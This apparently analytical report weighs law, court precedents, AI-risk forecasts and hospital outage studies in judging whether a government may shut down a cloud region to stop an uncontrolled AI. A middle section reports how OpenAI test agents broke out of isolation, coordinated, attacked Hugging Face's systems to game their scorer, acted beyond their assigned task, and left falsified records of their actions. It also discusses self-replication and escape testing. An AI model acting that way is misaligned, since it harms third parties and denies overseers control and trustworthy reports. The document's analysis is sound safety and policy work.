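The March 2026 strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres led lawyers to explain how the law of war applies to buildings that house other people's servers. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* sets out two tests. An attacker may target only a building that contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and whose destruction would offer a "definite military advantage". Even then, the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

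The US Defense Department's manual says a "definite" advantage cannot be "merely hypothetical or speculative". Attackers must have enough information beforehand, and if in doubt, they must treat the building as civilian. Iranian state television said the strikes were meant "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy. Just Security replies that nobody may attack a building to find out whether it is a military target. A government that disabled a cloud region to see whether the suspicious activity stopped would be making a similar mistake, although hospitals can recover more easily from an outage than from a fire.

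The reason for this strictness is that nearly any building could help an enemy in some way, so an attacker who could count every possible advantage could treat almost any building as a target. The same worry applies to a government that can justify a shutdown by imagining a worse catastrophe. Buzatu (2026), in *Bombing Clouds*, adds that the opacity of cloud systems makes verification especially hard. In the cloud-region case, the provider's logs could resolve much of the doubt, but only if the provider and the host state cooperated.

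Magnitude still has some relevance, however. Just Security describes doubt as a continuum, and says that how much doubt an attacker can accept depends on the value of the desired effect, the probability of achieving it, the degree of uncertainty, and the harm to civilians if the target is misidentified. These correspond roughly to *M*, *e*, *p* and *H* in the break-even formula. A commander facing a very dangerous weapon could therefore act on weaker evidence than one facing a supply truck. But the presumption of civilian status would normally protect a region that is 91.7% likely to contain no uncontrolled AI, and it is hard to say how large a threat would overcome that presumption.

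The law of war also counts only some collateral harm. Deaths from the loss of critical medical services count if the attacker could have foreseen them. Disruption to banking counts only if it causes physical harm, such as severe hunger. In the cloud-region case, the 200 patients would count, and most of the failed card payments would not. Lawyers disagree about civilian servers in a building that also holds military ones, though both sides count the deaths of patients. The United States and Israel treat the whole of an indivisible building as a military target, so damage to its civilian parts doesn't count. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says an attacker must consider those parts and spare them where feasible.

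In *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, Moffet and Travers (2026) consider the Iranian strikes likely war crimes, whereas Just Security finds too little public information for a definitive judgment. A physical strike can't be limited to particular servers in a shared building, so Moffet and Travers think such strikes risk being indiscriminate even when some of the servers are military. They point out that hospitals may keep patient data there and that water and electricity systems may depend on the same machines. By this argument, a government that could disable only the AI's accounts could not justify cutting the power to everyone.

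The law of war applies here only by analogy unless there is an armed conflict. A host government that ordered a provider to switch off the region would not be fighting anyone, and an uncontrolled AI is not an enemy army. But a foreign government that bombed the region would probably start a conflict with the host, as Iran did with the Gulf states, and the law of war would then apply directly. The foreign government could also no longer rely on necessity. According to the ICRC's *necessity defence*, an entry in its online casebook, the law of war was written for emergencies and allows that excuse only where it explicitly says so.

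### A tiny risk of total loss

Courts have come closest to judging a risk of human extinction in the lawsuits over the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. In March 2008, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt US involvement in the collider. They feared that it would destroy the Earth by making a black hole, or a strange form of matter that would convert everything it touched into more of itself.

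In *Sancho v. Department of Energy*, the court dismissed the case without ruling on the physics. The plaintiffs had relied on a law that requires environmental reviews of major federal actions. The judge ruled that the collider was not a major federal action, because the United States had paid for less than a tenth of its construction and did not control it. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010 for a different reason. To sue in a US federal court, a plaintiff has to show a concrete injury, and the judges held that a "speculative fear of future harm" is not one. They did not consider whether a plaintiff should need less evidence when the feared harm is the loss of the whole planet.

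The German Constitutional Court answered that question in a February 2010 order. A German woman living in Switzerland argued that her government had to use its influence to stop the collider experiments, because the constitution obliges the state to protect life. The court refused to hear the complaint. It said she had to explain coherently how the collider could cause the damage, and that a general distrust of accepted physics was not enough. The alleged size of the disaster did not release her from this duty. Otherwise, anyone could challenge any activity by alleging a terrible enough outcome, as in Pascal's mugging.

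The same court had given more weight to the size of the possible harm in its 1978 *Kalkar* decision, about a nuclear reactor. Given how serious a nuclear accident would be, it said, even a remote probability was enough to trigger the legislature's duty to protect people. Citizens had to accept only the residual risks that lay beyond the limits of practical reason. The two decisions are compatible because the collider complaint gave no credible account of how the harm would happen. In *Kalkar*, everyone understood how a reactor could release radiation, and the open question was how likely that was.

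The evidence on uncontrolled AI falls somewhere between that in the collider and reactor cases. Researchers can describe how an AI might attack a power grid or help someone make a pathogen, which is more than the collider plaintiff offered, but they lack the decades of engineering data that the reactor's designers had. *Kalkar* also concerned a duty to regulate an industry, which the state could meet with licences and inspections. The court did not say that a remote probability would justify killing people to remove the danger.

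No court reached the merits, so in *The Black Hole Case* (2009) the law professor Eric Johnson considered how a court could. A judge can't check the physics, and most of the available experts work in the field whose members want the collider to run. Cost-benefit analysis doesn't help much either, because the loss of everyone has no agreed value. A court couldn't award damages afterward, because nobody would be left to pay or collect them.

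Johnson suggests that the judge examine the people and institutions behind the assurance of safety. The judge would ask whether the theory could be defective, whether the scientific work could contain errors, and whether the scientists had been too ready to believe each other or had an interest in the answer. Johnson also looks at how the argument changed. Physicists first argued that an accelerator couldn't make black holes, then that such black holes would evaporate, and later that dense stars had survived similar collisions with cosmic rays. A judge can evaluate this series of new reasons for the same conclusion without a degree in physics, though it isn't proof of bias, since science often progresses that way.

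In the cloud-region case, patients would probably be the ones going to court, to prevent a shutdown, and the harm they feared would be concrete enough to get them a hearing. A judge could put Johnson's questions to the agency that raised the alarm, asking whether the people who designed the detection test also interpreted the result, and whether the agency would face more blame for a missed AI than for an outage. The judge should ask the same questions of anyone who says that the hospitals will cope. The answers could show whose estimates deserve trust, but they would not produce a value for *p*, and an agency with only a few hours might be unable to provide them.

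### Innocent people in an airliner and a theatre

The collider cases involved no certain deaths, since stopping the machine would have meant losing only money and knowledge. In two other cases, the precaution meant the deaths of innocent people.

In January 2003, an armed man took a motor glider, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. He landed safely, but the incident, coming after the attacks of 11 September 2001, led Germany to pass an Aviation Security Act. The act allowed the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down an aircraft if someone was going to use it to kill people and nothing else could stop them. People who often travelled by air challenged the law, and the Constitutional Court struck it down in February 2006.

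One ground was that the constitution did not let the armed forces use military weapons in such a case. The other was human dignity. The court held that a state which shoots down innocent passengers to save people on the ground treats them as objects and denies them the value that every human being has. It didn't matter that the passengers would probably die within minutes, because the constitution protects life regardless of how long it will last. The court also rejected the idea that people who board a plane consent to being shot down if it is hijacked. The state also has a duty to protect the people on the ground, but only by means the constitution allows.

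The court noted that officials would often have to decide within minutes, on incomplete reports, and that the situation on board could change before they acted. But it would have struck down the law even if officials could be certain, and even if more people on the ground were at risk, so neither *p* nor *M* made a difference. If the same reasoning applied to the patients, the break-even formula would be irrelevant.

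The patients resemble the passengers because they are innocent, have no say, and depend on the same machines as the dangerous AI. Their claim is stronger in that most of them would survive if the government did nothing, unless the catastrophe reached them too. But the missile was certain to kill everyone on board, whereas doctors can keep treating patients during a shutdown, and each patient has a good chance of survival. Nobody knows in advance which patients would die, and governments accept such statistical deaths whenever they close a hospital ward or decide not to fund a treatment. The judgment is therefore a weak precedent against a shutdown that hospitals have prepared for. It is a stronger precedent if the government knows that the region runs equipment keeping particular patients alive, because cutting that off would be much closer to shooting down the plane.

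*Finogenov v. Russia* came closer to treating risk in this way. In October 2002, about 40 armed attackers took more than 900 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. They placed explosives in the auditorium and demanded that Russian forces leave Chechnya. On the third day, security forces pumped a narcotic gas through the ventilation system and stormed the building. The explosives did not go off, but about 130 hostages died, most of them from the gas.

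In 2011, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the authorities had good reason to fear an explosion that would kill a great many people, and that storming the theatre could seem the lesser evil. They did not have to prove that the attackers would detonate the bombs. The court found that the gas, though dangerous, left the hostages a high chance of survival if the rescue went well, so the decision to use it did not violate the right to life.

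The rescue did violate it, because the services shared too little information, evacuation began late, and the theatre had too few medical staff and too little equipment. The court gave the authorities considerable leeway over whether to storm the building, because that was an urgent decision about a threat they did not control. It was stricter about the rescue because they had had time to plan it.

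The threshold in *Finogenov* is lower than in the dam case, since a well-founded fear was enough. But the authorities could see armed attackers and had strong grounds for believing the bombs were real. An 8.3% chance that an AI is present is a much weaker basis for fear. The distinction between the decision and the rescue applies more directly to a shutdown. A government might be justified in ordering one and still violate the patients' right to life by failing to warn hospitals, arrange transfers or restore critical systems first. It could hardly argue that it lacked time to prepare if it had known for years that such an emergency was possible.

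The most important difference is who stood to benefit. The explosion would have killed the hostages themselves, so the gas may have improved their chances. Suppose the hospitals in the cloud region have 20,000 patients and a shutdown kills 200 of them, an added 1% risk of death for each patient. In the extinction case, the shutdown removes a tenth of the risk from the AI, so it improves an average patient's chance of survival only if the probability of extinction is above 10%. With *r* at zero, the government's threshold was 1 in 4 million. If the probability is between those two figures, the shutdown saves lives in expectation by making the patients worse off for the benefit of everyone else, which is what the German court objected to.

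Both cases also concerned people on the state's own territory. A foreign government that ordered the shutdown would have to answer to its own courts under its constitution, but it is much less clear whether patients abroad could rely on that constitution or on the European Convention.

### When a state's survival is at stake

The German court did not decide whether citizens might have to give up their lives to prevent an attack that would destroy the state and its legal order, because the Aviation Security Act was not about attacks of that kind. The International Court of Justice had left a similar question open ten years earlier, in its advisory opinion on nuclear weapons.

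The UN General Assembly had asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. In July 1996, the court replied that their threat or use would generally be contrary to the law of armed conflict. But it could not reach a definite conclusion about an extreme case of self-defence in which "the very survival of a State would be at stake". The judges split seven to seven on this part, and the president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, decided it with his casting vote.

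Roscini sees the opinion as support for judging self-defence by its purpose. On this view, a state may use the force it needs to stop an attack, even if that force does more damage than the attack, and nuclear weapons are not ruled out in advance when the state's survival is at stake. That would be the strongest support in these cases for the idea that the size of a threatened harm can justify relaxing ordinary limits. But the court declined to say that such a use would be lawful, and Bedjaoui wrote separately that its silence did not leave open that possibility. Three of the judges who voted against the passage did so because they thought nuclear weapons were unlawful in every case. The court also said that proportionate force in self-defence must still comply with the law of war, including its protection of civilians.

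A government could argue that an AI capable of causing extinction threatens the survival of every state and therefore falls into the gap. Political leaders sometimes claim a "supreme emergency" on similar grounds. A government could hardly make that argument in the 10,000-death case, except perhaps on behalf of a very small country. Even in the extinction case, the court was considering a state that strikes back at its attacker, whereas the state that hosts the cloud region has attacked nobody. The court also assumed that survival was at stake, so it gave no guidance on how probable a state's destruction must be before the exception, if there is one, applies.

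## Forecasts, laboratory tests and incidents as evidence of the threat

To decide whether to disable the cloud region, the government needs *p*, the probability that the AI behind this alarm will cause a catastrophe if the region keeps running. The detection test's error rates help show how likely the alarm is to be genuine. The government also needs *q*, the probability that a genuine uncontrolled AI would cause a catastrophe if nobody disabled the region. For *q*, people cite surveys of experts, laboratory tests and past incidents, none of which measures it directly.

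### Surveys and forecasts

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its fourth survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. Portfolio, a Hungarian news site, reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading venues. About 10% replied, and the group analysed 1,580 sets of answers. The median respondent gave the worst outcomes a 10% chance, up from 5% in 2023. The mean was 18.3%, and a quarter of respondents gave at least 25%.

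*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces the 2023 wording of the question, which describes the worst outcomes as "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question sets no date. It also includes futures in which everyone lives but humanity permanently loses its power, so the answers overstate the respondents' probability of extinction. This matters because the break-even formula counts deaths.

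Nine in ten of the invited researchers did not reply, and staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the framing of the 2023 question. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, four versions of the question got similar answers that year. In the peer-reviewed account, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the version, gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. All four versions, however, asked about outcomes that severe. The *FAQ* also reports that 95% of the people who began the survey finished it, which addresses the worry about people dropping out halfway but not about those who never started. Portfolio reports that when a separate study let more than 4,000 AI researchers name any concern,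 only 3% put existential risk first. Someone can believe in a 10% chance of extinction and still worry more about other things, but the contrast suggests that some of the 10% answers may not reflect much thought.

Estimates also depend heavily on who answers. At a public event at Harvard, the audience's mean estimate on a similar question was 50.5% before the discussion, about three times the researchers' 2023 mean. The study attributes this partly to the audience having chosen to attend.

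The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) comes closer to what the formula requires, because its questions specify deaths and dates. In May and June 2026, the institute asked a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public to estimate the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. An earlier round, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), had 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

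The table gives the experts' median answers alongside older ones from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran in 2022 and reported on in 2023. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained.

| Forecasters | Outcome | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | Over 10% of people die | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
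| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | Over 10% of people die | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Over 10% of people die | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% of people die | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The 169 participants in the tournament spent four months trying to persuade each other and had incentives to succeed. At the end, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was still eight times the superforecasters'. The superforecasters' track record doesn't settle who is right, because nobody has tested them on questions that take most of a century to resolve. A later exercise brought together 22 people who already disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the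 sceptics put it at 0.12%.

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, find that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds that some experts consider loss of control implausible and others consider it likely.

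Some people inside the field give much higher figures. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Klainerman also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% within a decade was not unreasonable, but added that "Nobody knows how to estimate it". These people know the technology well, but alarmed insiders are also the most likely to publish an estimate.

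### From a century-long forecast to one alarm

Suppose the government accepted 10% as the probability that AI causes extinction by 2100. It could not use this figure as *p*, because the century's risk is spread over every AI that might get out of control. If there will be *N* such AIs, each with the same independent chance *q* of causing extinction, then the probability *P* that at least one does so is

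*P* = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

With *P* at 10%, *q* is about 1% if *N* is 10, and about 0.01% if *N* is 1,000. Multiplying by the 8.3% chance that a single alarm is genuine gives a *p* of about 1 in 1,200 in the first case and 1 in 115,000 in the second. The threshold in the extinction case was about 1 in 10,000, assuming a 1 in 100,000 chance that the shutdown itself leads to extinction. The same 10% forecast therefore supports the shutdown if uncontrolled AIs are rare but not if they are common, and the surveys don't provide *N*.

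Two further assumptions in this calculation bias *q* in opposite directions. The calculation attributes the whole 10% to uncontrolled AIs, which makes *q* too high, because some respondents were surely thinking of people who use AI as a weapon. It also makes no allowance for the dangerous systems that a forecaster who says 10% presumably expects governments and companies to stop in time. The government needs the probability of catastrophe if it leaves an AI running, which could be much higher.

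Even less evidence is available for the 10,000-death case. The Forecasting Research Institute did ask about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%. The superforecasters, who in 2022 had been less worried than the experts about extinction, were slightly more worried about harm on this scale. But forecasters most often expected such events to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, neither of which requires an AI to have escaped human control.

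Thresholds that mix deaths with money are also hard to interpret. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in late 2025, 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. Its examples of such an outcome are a million deaths and a loss of $100 billion. At the $9 million per death that US agencies use, $100 billion is equivalent to about 11,000 deaths, so the first example is about 90 times as severe as the second. It would therefore be a mistake to quote the result as a 10% chance of a million deaths.

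### Laboratory tests

Tests show more directly what an AI could do after an alarm. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how well these models perform the tasks involved in copying themselves to other machines. Success rates rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The institute cautioned that an attempt would be unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, where the AI would face defences missing from the tests.

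The 60% is a success rate on test tasks, and converting it into a probability of escape requires assumptions about things the tests don't measure. Suppose an escape required five steps and an AI had a 60% chance at each. It would complete all five only 8% of the time. If it could try 30 times without anyone noticing, its chance of succeeding at least once would be 91%. The result depends mostly on how soon the people watching the servers notice a failed attempt.

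In February and March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, studied the risk of escape with access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), a summary of the assessment, reports that agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments" but could not make them highly robust against efforts to shut them down. This bears on *e*, the share of the risk that a shutdown removes. It suggests that a prompt shutdown would probably have worked in early 2026, and perhaps that something much milder than disabling a region would have too, though newer models may be harder to remove.

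Test conditions can exaggerate or understate the danger. Developers often switch off safeguards to measure the most a model can do, so the version customers use may do less. But testing a single agent doesn't measure what many agents can do together, as OpenAI discovered in July 2026 when it lost control of one of its tests.

### The Hugging Face incident

The test measured whether models could find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks over many steps, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, later investigated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files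 in less than a week. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

The agents were apparently trying to pass the test. Many of them had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and they looked for ways to trick the program that scored their work. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scoring worked. OpenAI had never put in place the check they were trying to get round, so the answers they already had would have passed. The agents acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task, but they joined in anyway.

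In July, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* described the motive as stealing solutions to the test. Investigators did not establish a different motive until late August, and they had six days on OpenAI's premises and over a thousand transcripts. A government with only a few hours to decide would have had to act on the first account.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents in the July test reached the public internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July and connected it with Hugging Face the next day, 12 days after the agents had got out. The two companies made the connection by matching login credentials that OpenAI found among the agents' files with ones that Hugging Face had already replaced.

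Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that there had been earlier alarms. Other agents had got onto the internet by 26 May, and an internal team noticed some of this forbidden access around then. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity. Responders traced it to the same kind of test, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken over a shared internal service. It took the service offline but restarted the tests two days later. People underestimated these genuine alarms, whereas the main worry in the cloud-region case is false alarms.

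The agents ran their own code on 41 server workers in Hugging Face's production systems, gained administrator-level access to some of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI says its products and customer data were unaffected.

To contain the agents, OpenAI stopped the test on 20 July, closed their message channels, deleted 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and restricted the research machines' access to the outside. It reported that it had shut down all work with the model family chiefly responsible by 23 July, then found one more version in use and shut that down on 29 July. OpenAI needed nine days even though it controlled the machines and knew which models it was looking for. A government that disabled a foreign region for 72 hours would have neither advantage. The cleanup also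 involved more than stopping the models, because on 19 July agents running a different model had regained administrator access using material earlier agents had left behind.

This incident was probably not loss of control as the International AI Safety Report defines it, because OpenAI regained control in days and could bear the burden of doing so. It used the selective measures that the government in the hypothetical case would prefer, and did not disable anything like a cloud region.

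The incident also raises doubts about the evidence behind future alarms. METR found that at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained false records of what an agent had done. These cases were small trials, apparently meant to fool the scoring program rather than people, but METR could not rule out that it had missed larger ones. If an AI can alter records, it is harder to find a second test that is independent of the first.

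### How often would an incident become a catastrophe?

The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across the major AI companies, besides the Hugging Face incident. None of them became a catastrophe, which is some evidence about *q*. If *n* independent and comparable incidents have all ended without a catastrophe, the standard 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is roughly 3/*n*.

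If there have been 60 harmless incidents, the upper limit on *q* is 5%. After one alarm with an 8.3% chance of being genuine, *p* would be at most about 0.4%. That is well below the 4% threshold in the 10,000-death case, so the record would be evidence against the shutdown. After a second alarm, the limit on *p* would be just over 4%, and the record would no longer be enough to decide whether to shut down. In the extinction case, the record would be evidence against a shutdown after one alarm only if it showed that *q* was below about 1 in 800, which would take around 2,500 harmless incidents.

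Even the first of these results is fragile, because people stopped the incidents they knew about. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and nobody knows what they would have done with another month of access. The next AI may also be more capable than the ones in the record.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) breaks the path to extinction into stages, such as the harm spreading, attempts to stop it failing and survivors failing to recover. It argues that evidence for one stage does not support the whole path. The July incident is strong evidence that agents can get out of a test and break into another company, but it provides almost no evidence about the later stages, because the agents got no further.

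People on both sides of the debate cite the incident. Sceptics can point out that the agents were running without the usual safeguards and were trying to pass a test. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's account of the attack, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI says the safeguards in its public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. On this reading, the incident was a serious laboratory security failure that did limited damage, and the people responsible have since fixed much of what went wrong.

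The same facts can be read with more alarm. Hundreds of agents attacked a company over a test score, which suggests that an AI could cause a catastrophe without hating anyone, and the developer took more than a week to find out. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) mentions the attack in explaining why researchers are worried, and quotes the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who estimates a greater than 10% chance of human extinction from AI within a decade. Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

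The alarmed reading seems right that agents can get out easily and that their developers can easily miss it, so a government should take an alarm more seriously. In the earlier false-alarm example, if the share of checks that involve a real uncontrolled AI rose from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the share of alarms that are genuine would rise from 8.3% to about 48%. The sceptics are right that the damage was limited, but their evidence comes from agents with a narrow goal whose access ended within days. It doesn't show that *q* is low for an AI with other goals and more time.

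An investigation could narrow this disagreement by testing whether such agents would do more serious harm in other circumstances. METR had listed this among the questions an independent inquiry should ask after an incident, but it was outside the scope that METR and OpenAI agreed for July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also notes that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, which left out the agents' later activity on OpenAI's own systems.

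## What outages have done to hospitals and payments

The 200 hospital deaths from the shutdown in the cloud-region case are so far only an assumption, made so that the arithmetic could be done. Past outages can show whether that number is reasonable. None of them was a deliberate 72-hour shutdown, but hospitals have lost the use of their computers because of a faulty software update and ransomware, which is malicious software that locks an organisation's files until it pays, and researchers have tried to measure the harm.

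### A failure that mostly lasted hours

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. Technicians had to repair each machine by hand. At Mass General Brigham, the largest health system in Massachusetts, 45,000 computers went down and staff switched to paper, according to Healthcare Brew's *checking in on mass general brigham two years after the crowdstrike outage* (2026). Advisory Board (2024) reported that Mass General Brigham cancelled all its non-urgent operations and appointments but stayed open.

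*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) measured how far the outage spread among US hospitals. The researchers were already scanning hospitals' internet addresses to detect ransomware attacks, so they could compare the day of the outage with the two weeks on either side. Of the 2,232 hospitals they could observe, 759 (34%) had services that stopped responding. They examined 1,098 of these services by hand and judged that 239 directly concerned patient care, including access to scans, health records and fetal monitoring.

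In the address scans, 58% of outages ended within six hours and about 8% lasted more than 48 hours, so a 72-hour shutdown would last longer than at least nine in ten of those outages.

The study collected no data on patients' health, so it can't show whether anyone died. A scan from outside also can't show whether doctors had found a way around the problem. All the hospitals belonged to organisations that used the same brand of records software, so other hospitals may have done better or worse.

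### Patients who were already in hospital

*Hacked to Pieces?*, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, provides the best evidence on deaths. It links 74 ransomware attacks, which hit 163 US hospitals between 2016 and 2021, to claims data from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. In the first week of an attack, patient numbers fell by 17–25%, and 26% fewer emergency patients arrived by ambulance. Numbers recovered within two to three weeks.

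A hospital under attack sends ambulances elsewhere and ends up with a different mix of patients, so simply counting deaths would mislead. The researchers therefore studied patients who were already in hospital on the day the attack came to light. They compared these patients with people whose stay had ended in the previous five weeks, then made the same comparison at hospitals in the same state that had not been attacked. They needed the second comparison because patients in hospital on a given day tend to be sicker than recent discharges, with or without an attack.

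The attacks raised the risk of dying in hospital by 0.77 percentage points, or about 21%. The increase was 1.2 points, or 36%, when the comparison group was hospitals attacked later. In the 31 attacks where news reports mentioned diverted ambulances or delayed care, the increase was between 1.28 and 1.87 points. For patients admitted during the first week of an attack, it was 0.43 to 0.54 points, but that result is less reliable because hospitals could choose whom to admit.

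The final version of *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) appeared in an economics journal. Its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), puts the increase for patients already in hospital at 34–38%, close to the higher of the two earlier estimates.

There are two reasons for caution about these deaths. The 0.77-point estimate in the working paper narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance (*P* = 0.07). More importantly, the paper found no similar increase in deaths within 30 days of discharge, a measure that seems to include deaths in hospital. The data don't show why. Perhaps some of the patients who died would have died within weeks anyway, and the attacks shortened their lives by days or weeks. Or perhaps the effect was real but hard to detect among the many other deaths in the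 month after a hospital stay.

### WannaCry and a missing rise in deaths

On 12 May 2017, ransomware called WannaCry spread around the world and infected 34 hospital trusts in England's National Health Service (NHS). A trust runs one or more hospitals. That evening, a researcher activated a "kill switch" that stopped the spread, but staff at infected trusts worked on paper for much of the following week. Five trusts diverted ambulances.

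*A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) compared the week of the attack with the rest of April to June, and infected trusts with the others. Infected trusts admitted about 6% fewer patients and cancelled 13,500 outpatient appointments. The researchers found no difference in deaths.

This is weak evidence that hospitals can lose their computers for a week without killing anyone. The researchers counted only deaths in accident and emergency departments, which average about 0.3 per trust per day. Their 95% confidence interval ran from 0.1 fewer deaths per trust per day at infected trusts than at other trusts to 0.1 more. Over seven days at 34 trusts, the upper end would be about 24 extra deaths on top of a normal total of about 71. The study therefore can't rule out an increase of a third, which is roughly what the US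 researchers found. It also left out deaths on the wards, where the US patients were.

One later analysis does connect WannaCry with deaths. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* found that English hospitals affected by the attack had a mortality index about 7 points higher in 2017. Such indices usually set the expected number of deaths at 100. If this one did, 7 points would mean about 7% more deaths over the year. To cause that increase in one bad week, deaths that week would have had to be nearly five times the normal number, and someone would surely have noticed. It is more likely that the hospitals with outdated computers also had other problems that raised their mortality.

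### The Synnovis attack and one patient's death

On 3 June 2024, ransomware hit Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. The hospitals kept their own computers but lost most of their laboratory capacity. According to NHS England's *Latest media statement on Synnovis cyber-attack*, the two worst-affected trusts postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures. They couldn't match donated blood to each patient, so they gave everyone type O, which is safe for all. That contributed to a national shortage of type O blood. Other laboratories took on some of the testing, and recovery took more than three months.

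One patient at King's College Hospital died unexpectedly during the attack. The BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* (2025) reports that the trust's investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result. The patient might have died without the attack, so this finding does not show that the attack killed them. Infostart's *Először felelhet egy hacker emberölés miatt* (2026) reports that British police are considering whether to investigate the death as a homicide, which could be a first for a cyberattack.

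Counts of the other injuries vary. The BBC cites a report of one severe and 14 moderate cases of harm, while Digital Health's *Synnovis cyber attack caused two cases of severe patient harm* cites data showing two severe and 11 moderate cases. The first official figures had recorded no severe cases, so an official who relied on them would have underestimated the harm.

An investigation of individual patients can also miss deaths that a statistical study would find. If a delayed scan raises a very sick patient's risk of death from 4% to 5%, and the patient dies, nobody can tell from the medical notes whether the delay was responsible. But among 1,000 such patients, the delays would cause about ten extra deaths. One confirmed death in London is therefore not an estimate of the total.

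### Why the findings differ

The three studies could all be right, because much of their apparent disagreement comes from what each one counted. Tully and colleagues counted failed services, Ghafur and colleagues counted deaths in emergency departments, and McGlave and colleagues counted deaths among elderly inpatients.

The outages also differed in which systems failed. Doctors without electronic records may not know a patient's allergies or current medicines. When a laboratory fails, as in London, they still have the records but have to wait for test results. Ransomware inside a hospital can disable records, scanners and drug pumps at the same time. McGlave and colleagues found that outpatient revenue from imaging fell by 44% in the first week, which suggests many of the attacked hospitals could hardly use their scanners.

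Most of these hospitals also had help nearby. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* links an attack on one hospital to disruption at neighbouring emergency departments. But McGlave and colleagues found that neighbouring hospitals took in nearly all the emergency patients that attacked hospitals turned away, and that deaths among the neighbouring hospitals' own patients did not increase. The rest of the NHS also took in the patients diverted during WannaCry, though Ghafur and colleagues warn that nobody knows what would have happened if many more hospitals had been infected.

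A regional shutdown could be worse than the studies suggest, mainly because neighbouring hospitals and the laboratory they share may all depend on the same cloud region. If they do, they will lose their systems at the same time, and ambulances may have nowhere better to go.

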